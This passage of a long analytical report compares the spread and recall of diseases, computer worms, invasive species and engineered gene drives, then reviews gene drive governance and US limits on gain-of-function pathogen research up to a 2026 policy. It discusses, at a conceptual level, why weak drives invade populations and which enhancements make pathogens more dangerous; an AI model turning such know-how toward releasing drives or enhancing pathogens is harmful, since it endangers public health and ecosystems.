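The kind of organism also matters a great deal. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues cite a database of attempts to remove vertebrates such as rats from islands, with 784 successes and 88 failures. In the Galápagos, only 4 of 30 plant eradication projects succeeded. One reason is that seeds can survive unseen in the soil for years. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* lists long-lived seeds and large infestations among the obstacles that researchers cite most often. Surviving animals can sometimes be found with the help of other animals. To clear goats from the Galápagos, conservationists released sterilised females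 treated with hormones to draw out the remaining goats.

Eradication that works on an island may fail on a continent, where animals can return from neighbouring land. In an older feasibility study, *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien wrote that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest from any continent. More recent results are somewhat more encouraging. *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* reviews 15 large removal programmes, 12 of which succeeded, though some of those 12 need continuing work to keep the animals from coming back.

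### Release thresholds

Some things die out unless people release them in large enough numbers. One cause is what biologists call the Allee effect. Animals in a very small population may fail to find mates or defend themselves, so their numbers fall (R is below 1) even where a larger population would grow (R is above 1).

Suppose that a moth population halves each year when it is below 200 and doubles when it is above 200. If 50 moths escape, about 25 remain after a year and about 12 after two, without any intervention. If 400 escape, there are 800 after a year. The threshold also makes an established population easier to eradicate. If there were 10,000 moths, people would have to remove a little more than 9,800, and the rest would die out. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues cite evidence of an Allee effect in the gypsy moth in the United States, where patches below a critical size do not persist.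 They also mention unpublished work suggesting that strong Allee effects are rare in many groups of animals, so a regulator should not assume that a new species has one.

A small release can also die out by luck, even without a threshold. If each case infects a random number of others, averaging 1.5, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out about 42% of the time, and one that starts from ten cases dies out about once in 6,000 times. Without a threshold, each new escape is another chance for the spread to take hold. Some designers of gene drives have tried to build one in because it protects against every small release, including repeated ones if they are far enough apart.

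### Adaptation to countermeasures

A countermeasure that works at first may stop working. Suppose isolation and vaccines have reduced R to 0.8, and then a variant appears that spreads 50% more easily. R rises to 1.2, and the outbreak grows again even though the same measures are in place. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues describe several such changes during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Alpha variant caused a surge in the United Kingdom that required strict new measures. Omicron largely evaded the antibodies people had from vaccination or earlier infection, and some variants made antibody treatments less effective.

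Treatments can favour the variants that resist them. A pathogen also has more opportunities to mutate in a large outbreak than in a small one, which is another drawback of responding late.

A programmer can plan software's adaptation before releasing it. Moore and colleagues considered worms whose code changes regularly, so that no single description identifies every copy. In the extreme case, defenders would need a separate filter for each infected machine, and filtering would be no better than blacklisting. Against a worm as fast as Code-Red, they would then have 20 minutes to respond instead of two hours. A technology can also resist a countermeasure from the start, as the Oregon bentgrass resisted Roundup.

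### What people can measure, and where the comparison fails

Researchers in the three fields measure similar things under different names.

| Quantity | Disease | Computer worm | Invasive species |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | People infected by each case | Machines infected by each machine | Growth per generation, after removals |
| Silent spread | Infections from people without symptoms | Infections before defenders identify a machine | Spread before the first record |
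| Doubling time | Often days | Minutes | Often years |
| Response time | Days to weeks | Minutes if automatic, days for a patch | Months to years |
| Reach of the response | Share of cases isolated and contacts traced | Share of network routes filtered | Share of the infested area cleared |
| Release threshold | Usually none, though small outbreaks may die out by chance | None in the simulations | Present in some species |
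| Adaptation | Mutation | Changing code | Resistance to pesticides |

The list is short partly because it is incomplete. For plants alone, *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant* (Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz, 2022) compiles 24 factors that earlier researchers had linked to whether eradication succeeds.

The formulas also rely on assumptions from the field they came from. Fraser and colleagues assumed that everyone in a community is equally likely to meet everyone else. But a few people caused a large proportion of SARS cases, and isolating them early would have prevented far more infections than isolating average patients. The assumption is more accurate for a computer worm that picks addresses at random, but poor for a weed that spreads mainly to the next field.

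How long each copy stays active also differs. Most people with influenza stop being infectious within days, so a few weeks of strict measures can end most infections. An infected computer may keep spreading a worm until someone cleans it, and a buried seed may sprout years after a weeding crew has left. Measures against worms and weeds therefore have to last much longer once R is below 1.

Success rates are also hard to compare because people define control differently. Pluess and her colleagues counted a campaign as successful only if authorities had declared the species eradicated, but health authorities have often accepted less. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues note that the British government aimed to keep R below 1 for mpox in 2022 and 2023 because it thought local elimination was impossible in that time, and that several governments used lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic mainly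 to protect hospitals. They add that a poor country may be unable to control an outbreak that a rich country could, and the disease can then spread back to the rich country.

The comparison is weakest for proliferation, because people can change their minds quickly. The number of people copying a design may fall sharply when a government announces a penalty, or jump when the price drops or a war begins, so past growth is a much less reliable guide to whether anyone can still stop the spread.

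## Could a released gene drive be called back?

Nobody has yet released an organism with an engineered gene drive into the wild, so the evidence on calling one back comes from models and caged insects. It suggests that people might be able to stop a drive but would probably not restore the original wild population.

### How a drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one at random to each offspring. A gene drive raises its own chance of being inherited by acting in the cells that make eggs and sperm. Most current designs use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive cuts the ordinary copy of the gene on the matching chromosome, and the cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. The cell then has two copies of the drive, so nearly all the animal's young inherit one.

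Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning the share of all copies of the gene that carry the drive. Let c be its conversion rate, the share of ordinary copies that it converts in animals that inherited one copy of each kind. If animals mate at random, a fraction q² of them inherit two drive copies and always pass one on. A fraction 2q(1 − q) inherit one, and they pass it on with probability (1 + c)/2. If the drive has no effect on survival or fertility, its frequency in the next generation is

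q' = q² + 2q(1 − q)(1 + c)/2 = q + cq(1 − q)

For an ordinary gene, c is zero and the frequency does not change. When c is 0.9, a drive that starts at 1% makes up more than half of all copies after seven generations.

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive (c = 0.9) | 1% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 37.3% | 58.4% | 80.2% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary neutral gene | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

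If a generation of mosquitoes took a month, officials who first noticed the drive at 1% would have about half a year before it was in the majority. Releasing the drive at a thousandth of that frequency would delay it by only about 11 generations, because it nearly doubles every generation while it is rare. The formula assumes a single well-mixed population, but wild mosquitoes live in scattered groups, and a drive would take longer to spread between them.

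Such an element can also spread unnoticed. During the twentieth century, a piece of self-copying DNA called the P element spread through wild fruit flies around the world. Biologists discovered this only afterwards, by comparing wild flies with laboratory stocks descended from flies caught decades earlier.

### Small escapes and resistance

A drive usually reduces the number of surviving offspring its carriers leave. If it reduces that number by a fraction s, the drive's reproduction number while it is rare is (1 + c)(1 − s). With c at 0.9, the drive spreads if s is below about 0.47.

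Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, used models based on laboratory data and found that even the least effective drives reported at the time were likely to be highly invasive. Some researchers had hoped that resistance would make an accidental escape harmless. Resistance can arise when a cell repairs a cut by joining the loose ends instead of copying the drive, leaving a changed sequence that the drive no longer recognises. In the models, resistance kept drives from reaching every animal in a large population, but releasing a small number of animals was often enough for a drive to invade the local population, and then others that exchanged very few animals with it.

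A rough calculation shows why a few carriers are enough. Suppose a weak drive converts only half of the ordinary copies it is paired with and reduces its carriers' surviving offspring by 20%. R is then 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If the number of offspring varies purely by chance, the line from a single carrier dies out about 69% of the time, but all the lines from ten carriers die out only about 2% of the time. Insects' breeding success varies more than this, so early extinction would be somewhat more likely. Resistance makes little difference at this stage because almost every copy paired with the drive is still ordinary.

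Resistance matters later in the drive's spread. If half of all cuts copy the drive and half produce a resistant gene, the two increase at the same rate until no ordinary copies remain, and the drive stops at about 50% of all copies of the gene. By then, about three quarters of the animals carry it. If the drive harms them, resistant animals leave more offspring and the drive declines. If it is nearly harmless, as a drive meant only to block malaria parasites might be, natural selection does little to remove it.

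*Transformative Approaches for Sustainable Weed Management*, a 2023 review, notes that genes resistant to a drive have appeared in experiments within one or two generations. In 2017, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive that damaged female fertility spread at first in caged malaria mosquitoes, then declined as resistant genes replaced it. A year later, the same group aimed a drive at part of a gene called *doublesex*, where almost any change makes females infertile, so resistant mutants could not take over. That drive reached every mosquito in the cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed. Overcoming resistance makes a drive more useful against malaria, but it also removes the one natural process that might have stopped the drive if it escaped.

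### Releasing a countermeasure

The simplest countermeasure is to release animals whose target sequence is already altered, so that the drive cannot cut it. *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?* (2020) explains that if this works, every animal ends up resistant, and the original wild population does not return. The method also works poorly against drives that do little harm to their carriers, because resistance then brings little advantage.

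A reversal drive cuts the first drive and replaces it with a copy of itself. Some reversal drives, known as brakes, cut the first drive but not wild genes. A brake gains its advantage only in animals that also carry the first drive, so it spreads slowly until the first drive is common.

Suppose that both convert 90% of their targets and that neither has any cost. Officials notice the drive at about 12% and release enough animals with the brake to make up 1% of gene copies. Extending the formula above to three kinds of gene gives these shares:

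| Generations after the brake's release | First drive | Brake | Wild gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| 3 | 56% | 2% | 42% |
| 6 | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| 9 | 57% | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 3% | 97% | under 0.1% |

The brake removes the drive only after the drive has replaced nearly all the wild genes, and the brake then takes their place. A larger or earlier release of the brake would save more of the wild population.

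If carrying the brake makes animals less likely to survive or reproduce, wild genes can begin to replace it once the first drive is scarce. Any surviving copies of the first drive can then spread through the recovering wild genes, and the brake increases again after them. *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives* (Vella, Gunning and colleagues, 2017) modelled several proposed countermeasures and found that, under some conditions, the drive and the countermeasure settled into a lasting mixture or rose and fell in cycles. The outcome could depend heavily on when people released the countermeasure and in how many animals.

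Geography also makes recall harder. Girardin, Calvez and Débarre (2019), in *Catch me if you can*, modelled a drive and a brake spreading across a landscape. They proved that if the drive leaves its carriers with more than half of normal fitness, the drive and the brake cannot both die out. Instead, both keep spreading into new territory and leave behind a shifting patchwork of genes. This result implies that drives that do less harm to their carriers are harder to remove.

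An immunising reversal drive avoids the slow start. It converts both wild genes and the first drive, so it increases faster than the first drive at any frequency, but it also puts a second engineered element into the whole population. Warmbrod and colleagues want a tested reversal drive before any field release, which would be hard to provide. *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives*, a 2022 review, called immunising reversal drives the most efficient design on paper but noted that nobody had tested them extensively in the laboratory, and that they might disappear from a population if they greatly reduced their carriers' fitness. Nearly all the countermeasures it examined aimed to stop or reverse a drive, and few dealt with the engineered genes left behind.

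Cage experiments have shown that a countermeasure can prevent a gene drive from collapsing a mosquito population. *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread* (2021) describes mosquitoes with a gene for a protein that blocks the drive's cutting enzyme. According to *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, caged populations with only the drive crashed after six generations, while those that also received the protective mosquitoes survived, with both the drive and the protective gene still present. Because the protein blocks the enzyme in any drive that uses it, releasing these mosquitoes could also obstruct a later, beneficial drive of the same type.

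These remedies matter most for drives that alter a population. *Gene Drive for Mosquito Control* (2017) calls drives that eradicate their host inherently limited, because they disappear with it. People who regretted the eradication would have to reintroduce the species from elsewhere, if it survived anywhere.

Two prominent laboratory results of 2025 concerned better drives, not ways of removing them. In July, American researchers reported in *Nature* that they had used a drive to spread a natural gene variant that hinders malaria parasites. Its frequency in caged mosquitoes rose from 25% to more than 90% in ten generations. In December, a team from Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute and Imperial College London reported in the same journal that it had engineered local mosquitoes in Tanzania to resist parasites taken from infected children. This strain lacks the cutting enzyme, so its new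 genes spread only when researchers cross it with a second strain that supplies the enzyme. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reported that the Ifakara scientist Dickson Lwetoijera presented the approach at a conference in Arusha in June 2026 as a way to stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria.

### Rules without a ban

Austin Burt, an evolutionary geneticist at Imperial College, proposed engineering drives of this kind in 2003. Burt calculated that such a drive could impose a burden heavy enough to eradicate a population in fewer than 20 generations, described possible ways of reversing the change, and warned against using the technology lightly. Burt went on to lead Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops modified mosquitoes for Africa.

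In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* that the evidence did not yet support releasing gene drive organisms, but that their possible benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. Noble and colleagues later objected that even in a trial meant to be contained, the gene drive could spread to other populations.

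Countries have discussed gene drives mainly under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties that the United States has never joined. In December 2016 the parties noted that their earlier general call for caution with synthetic biology could also apply to some organisms with gene drives, according to the text on InforMEA, a United Nations treaty database. They did not agree to write guidance on assessing the risks. ETC Group's *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016) quotes a biologist complaining that governments had also closed the expert group that could have written it.

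In November 2018 the parties went further, calling on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene drive organisms, even for experiments, only under certain conditions. These included a scientific risk assessment for each case, measures to manage the risks and, where appropriate, the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that the peasants' movement La Via Campesina had wanted a clear moratorium. Jim Thomas of ETC Group, which campaigns against the technology, was more satisfied, telling Down To Earth that the decision let local communities "step on the brakes". In remarks that The Scientist quotes, however, Thomas conceded that it was not a formal moratorium. It also carried no penalties beyond whatever a country's own laws on modified organisms provided.

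Later texts gave more weight to assessment and less to restriction. In 2024 the parties welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive organisms. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports such research, praised the guidance in its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) for considering possible benefits, including to human health, as well as risks. Thomas had approved of the 2018 decision partly because it mentioned only risks.

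In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military rulers ordered Target Malaria to stop all its work in the country, days after the project had released genetically modified mosquitoes near a village in the west. Officials sealed the project's insect facilities and said that the remaining samples would be destroyed. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Target Malaria had designed the release as a step towards one, to gain experience with a modification that would die out by itself. The government could therefore still change its mind effectively. If the mosquitoes had carried a drive that was already spreading, ordering the researchers to stop would not have removed it.

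Two months later the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy of judging synthetic biology case by case. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reported both votes. The coalition of supporters welcomed the policy in its *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025) but said it was "not a blanket endorsement". IUCN votes do not bind governments.

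The parties to the Convention returned to the subject in Nairobi in August 2026, where their scientific advisers prepared a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), with the disputed words in square brackets. The brackets enclose the whole paragraph on precaution and the choice between urging governments to take care and merely reminding them to. The main paragraphs do not mention gene drives. Delegates also disagreed on whether to set up another expert group to assess new applications, so the draft includes one paragraph that would create the group and another that calls it unnecessary.

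In *CBD*, an account for the critical organisation Third World Network, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026) report that Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania spoke in favour of a new group, and that the European Union and several other governments backed one in written statements. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it, and Australia and New Zealand also proposed ending the process. Tanzania supported the group although its own scientists are developing modified mosquitoes. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* instead stressed how often delegates had defended case-by-case scientific assessment.

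The full conference met in Yerevan that October and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The announcement does not give the terms of either decision and reports no moratorium. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long analysis of the main outcomes, has no separate section on synthetic biology and focuses on finance and missed targets for protecting nature.

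### Other people's borders, and deaths during the delay

The case for a ban rests on who would bear the consequences of a mistake. A drive that spreads through a species will cross any border that the species crosses, so the first government to approve a release decides for its neighbours too. In 2016, for example, New Zealand announced a plan to eliminate all its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and it was reportedly considering gene drives as one method. But the possums came from Australia, where they are native and protected, and a few carriers taken back there could threaten the original population. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned of such accidental spread and called for open international discussion. Esvelt was among the first to propose building drives with CRISPR, so the warning did not come from opponents of the field.

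Consent is the other difficulty. Moloo (2018) welcomed the Convention's requirement to obtain it but argued that somebody had to spell out what it meant before it was too late. A village can agree to a trial in which the insects die out within months, but it cannot agree on behalf of everyone whose mosquitoes a self-spreading drive might eventually reach, and there is no procedure for asking them all. People who refused later could not count on the drive being reversed. An international protocol in force since 2018 lets its members require whoever is responsible for damage from modified organisms to repair it, but that helps only if repair is possible.

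People who want to go ahead with gene drives point first to the malaria deaths that occur during any delay. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, about 1,670 a day, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (2026), by the scientist Fredros Okumu. Africa had 95% of the burden, and children under five accounted for about three quarters of malaria deaths there. Okumu argues that existing tools are becoming less effective. Some mosquitoes now survive important insecticides, parasites have become less sensitive to the main medicines, and annual cases rose by 2.9 million between 2023 and 2024 in Ethiopia alone. He wants African countries to test gene drives themselves and judge them on the results rather than on rumours.

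Suppose a drive would prevent a fifth of malaria deaths. At the 2024 rate, each year of delay after it was ready would mean about 122,000 more deaths. If it had only a one-in-four chance of working, the expected toll would still be about 30,000 deaths a year. Opponents can answer that other measures would save lives without the same risk. Okumu credits nets, medicines, spraying and vaccines with helping to prevent 14 million deaths since 2000, and reports that malaria programmes received $3.9 billion in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion. Closing that gap would save many people, but donors have not closed it, and more money for insecticides buys less protection where mosquitoes are resistant to them.

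The claim that outsiders are imposing the technology on Africa is also only partly true. Foreign institutions have funded and led much of the research. But according to Unitaid, a global health agency, an African Union expert panel identified gene drive mosquitoes as a promising option in 2018, and African ministers and the Union's Executive Council later endorsed its recommendation. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to work on a regional plan for governing such organisms, according to WHO's *African countries chart path for safe use of emerging genetic technologies* (2026). A regional agreement would cover more of the area where a drive might spread than one country's permit would.

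The two sides disagree more about research than about release. Nobody could responsibly release a malaria drive today, so a ban on release alone currently causes few deaths, if any. A ban that also stopped laboratory work and harmless preparatory trials would do more harm and less good, because people would learn little while they waited. The first release of a self-spreading drive will remain in dispute. Trials in cages and on islands can provide some of the missing evidence, and designers are working on drives that should stay local. But Noble and colleagues concluded that self-spreading drives suit purposes such as malaria prevention, where the aim is to affect every wild population of the target species. A government that approves the first release for such a purpose should therefore assume that it is approving a permanent change beyond its own territory.

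### Why nobody has released one

Deliberate use has been delayed mostly because the technology is not ready. Target Malaria says that all gene drive research still takes place in laboratories and that it hopes to hold field trials in an African country by 2030. It would first need more testing, a risk assessment, regulatory approval and local support. Even if the Convention had adopted no rules, the consortium would probably not have had a finished product to release.

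The technology's immaturity does not explain why there have been no accidents or reckless releases. A drive that is unfit for fighting malaria can still be able to invade a wild population, and judging by Noble and colleagues' findings, even weak drives probably could. Laboratories have had such drives in insects since 2015. That year, researchers from several competing groups agreed in *Science* on safeguards for their experiments, such as combining physical barriers with designs that cannot spread in the wild. Their caution and national laws requiring permits to release modified organisms probably did more to prevent an escape than the Convention did. It also helped that only a few specialised laboratories did the work, and that most of them depended on funders and public trust.

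International law has played little part so far. The 2018 decision gave critics conditions to cite and researchers a reason to seek consent, but no government has yet had to choose between following those conditions and using a drive that was ready to save lives. If Target Malaria keeps to its schedule, a government may face that choice by 2030.

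## Have limits on making pathogens more dangerous worked?

Unlike gene drives, pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times, so there are examples of people trying to stop the spread afterwards. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported escapes between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the wider community and 29 to deaths. The true number of escapes is probably higher, since laboratories and governments often have reasons not to report them.

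### Two escapes with different endings

In May 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-eastern China. H1N1 had stopped circulating in people 20 years earlier, so most people under 20 had no immunity. The virus soon spread to the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. China did not report its outbreak to the World Health Organization until May 1978, when it was too late to contain the virus. The illness was mostly mild in the young, but the virus's descendants kept circulating until another H1N1 virus displaced them in 2009.

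The evidence that the 1977 influenza virus came from a laboratory is mainly genetic. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so one that had spent 27 years infecting people or animals should have changed a great deal. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, the 1977 virus was almost identical to samples from 1950, which suggests that someone had stored it.

Nobody has established how the virus got out. It may have escaped in a laboratory accident or in a trial of a live vaccine. Some of the 1977 samples had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains, and the timing also fits a vaccine trial, because an outbreak of H1N1 at an American army base in 1976 had renewed interest in vaccines. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a World Health Organization meeting that April urged extreme caution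 with live vaccines made from the new strain, because they had heard that researchers outside Western Europe planned to test some. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that the virus had escaped. Most specialists now accept a laboratory origin, though *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* still describes the theories as unconfirmed.

The SARS virus also escaped, but health authorities contained it. After the epidemic ended in July 2003, laboratory escapes led to 13 SARS infections, according to *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS*. Six people were infected at work, in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, and the other seven infections all traced back to one of those six. Isolating patients and their contacts ended each outbreak. The same measures would probably have failed against the 1977 virus, because people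 without symptoms account for much more of influenza's spread.

Nobody is known to have made either virus more dangerous. Enhancing a pathogen could change the quantities that determine whether later correction works. Easier transmission raises R, evading tests increases silent spread, and resistance to vaccines or drugs removes countermeasures. If an escaped virus doubled its cases every week and isolation failed, one case would become about 67 million during a 26-week wait for a vaccine.

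Secrecy can delay the response further. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later. The lie did not lead to a pandemic because anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but a similar lie about an influenza leak might have.

People still dispute whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan or from wild or farmed animals. The dispute has strongly influenced American policy, but the case for limits does not depend on it, because the earlier leaks show that pathogens can escape from laboratories.

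### Pauses and reviews from 2011 to 2025

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. The US government had paid for the work. H5N1 had killed 59% of the people with recorded infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

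An American advisory board on biosecurity asked that the two papers leave out key details. Many scientists objected, and the board changed its position in 2012 after seeing revised versions (*Dual-use decision making*). Meanwhile, influenza researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. They extended it for about a year and ended it in January 2013, a month before the government issued new rules (Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

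In 2014, the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In 2017, the first Trump administration let funding resume but required a health department panel to review the riskiest experiments. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Critics say that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, kept paying for risky coronavirus work in Wuhan during the pause and never sent it to the panel. NIH officials denied that the work met the definition of gain-of-function research.

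A policy announced in May 2024 was meant to clarify which experiments needed review, and it extended review to more of them. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review. The policy also left funding agencies to decide which projects deserved the strictest scrutiny.

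The policy never took full effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In the meantime, agencies were to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June, NIH told researchers it would not accept requests for exceptions.

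In July 2025, NIH suspended 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, and hardly any involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report their riskiest projects. He said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the definition but continued. If he is right, many of the suspended projects were less dangerous than ones that continued.

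The lack of any confirmed pandemic from an enhanced pathogen is weak evidence that these limits worked. If the chance of such a pandemic were 0.5% a year without effective limits, there would be a 94% chance of going 12 years without one. Limits that halved the risk would raise that chance to only 97%, so 12 years without a pandemic would be likely whether or not the limits worked.

A better test is whether the limits covered the most dangerous work. The voluntary pause probably did best, because the people who agreed to it were doing the disputed experiments and knew which ones to stop, but it depended on their continued agreement. The later rules were enforced through government funding, but they relied on officials and researchers to identify risky projects that they had an interest in continuing.

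### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) replaced the earlier frameworks with a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July and released eight days later. It forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. To fall under the ban, research on a biological agent must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

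- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as heavy losses in farm trade or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The 2014 pause covered particular viruses, but the new definition can apply to any microbe.

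A second category, *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that experts judge to have more than a remote chance of leading to one of these outcomes. An independent body then reviews the project to make sure it will not cross into the banned category. It should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in a declared emergency or for national security.

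This only partly stops funding agencies from reviewing their own work, though NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has presented it as ending that practice. The agencies set up the review body and still make the final decision after receiving its advice. However, the body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which would let outsiders see how often it objects.

Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. Each year, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative declarations. If it audited the full 25% and its audits caught every false declaration they examined, a researcher who made one false declaration a year would have a 68% chance of being caught within four years. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit very few.

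Violators may lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. The same penalties can apply to a researcher who fails to notice and report an unexpected banned result. Researchers who think they may have produced one must stop work and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

A university that receives $100 million a year in federal life sciences grants could lose $500 million over five years under these penalties. Even a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $25 million, far more than most single projects are worth to the university. Shavell's problem of injurers who cannot pay is smaller here, because the government can withhold future funding that the university is counting on. The penalty also applies before any harm occurs, so nobody has to trace an outbreak to its source.

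### What the policy leaves out

The policy cannot stop privately funded research. Its first footnote says that Congress would have to pass a new law to end all such work in the United States. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must report its privately funded gain-of-function projects every year, but one that takes none is only encouraged to follow similar rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception covers only listed pathogens and toxins.

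Purely computational work is also mostly outside the ban. Researchers may use software to design a new biological agent unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The ban applies once they propose to make the agent. White House officials will convene a group to monitor how AI affects biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy does not forbid using AI in hazardous projects.

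Even for federally funded work, the policy started slowly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance, though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. Projects NIH had already flagged were to stay suspended until both existed, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused in September. The 90-day and 120-day deadlines passed in October and November without any widely reported announcement of the review body or final guidance.

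During the delay, the suspension still applies, but no project can be released from it because release requires the review body. A tuberculosis project that the reviewers might clear in an afternoon can therefore remain suspended until there are reviewers.

NIH (2026) has also proposed new safety rules for all its research with biohazards and opened the draft for comment from August to October. Such rules could reduce escapes of ordinary pathogens, which a ban on enhancement would not prevent.

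### Are the benefits worth the risk?

Critics object first to the policy's wording. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work ambiguous. Lipsitch said the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

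The policy's wording gives critics some grounds for complaint. It says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition of the banned category says to weigh the harm against possible medical benefits. A researcher cannot easily tell whether a promising vaccine study is banned or whether its possible benefits make it permissible. Gronvall adds that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it.

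The suspensions suggest that the fear of overreach is reasonable. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without working directly with the pathogens, according to a *Science* news report that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Critics also fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. Supporters of gain-of-function research say it helps officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and helps scientists develop treatments and vaccines. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

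Advocates of limits doubt those benefits. In *Pandemic influenza viruses*, Wain-Hobson (2013) argued that such experiments would neither predict a pandemic nor improve vaccines. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had still not appeared, while the risks remained. Bhattacharya made the same argument when the executive order was signed, adding that an accidental leak could cause a pandemic.

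The two sides would need to settle how likely the research is to start a pandemic and how many lives it saves that safer research could not. As a rough calculation, suppose that a laboratory has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so its research would have to save more than 1,000 lives a year to be worthwhile. If the chance were one in 10 million, saving two lives a year would be enough. Nobody knows the true chance well, and the benefit is also uncertain.

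The irreversibility effect supports a strict rule for the few experiments that could start a pandemic, but it gives no reason to suspend work on antibodies or slow-spreading bacteria.

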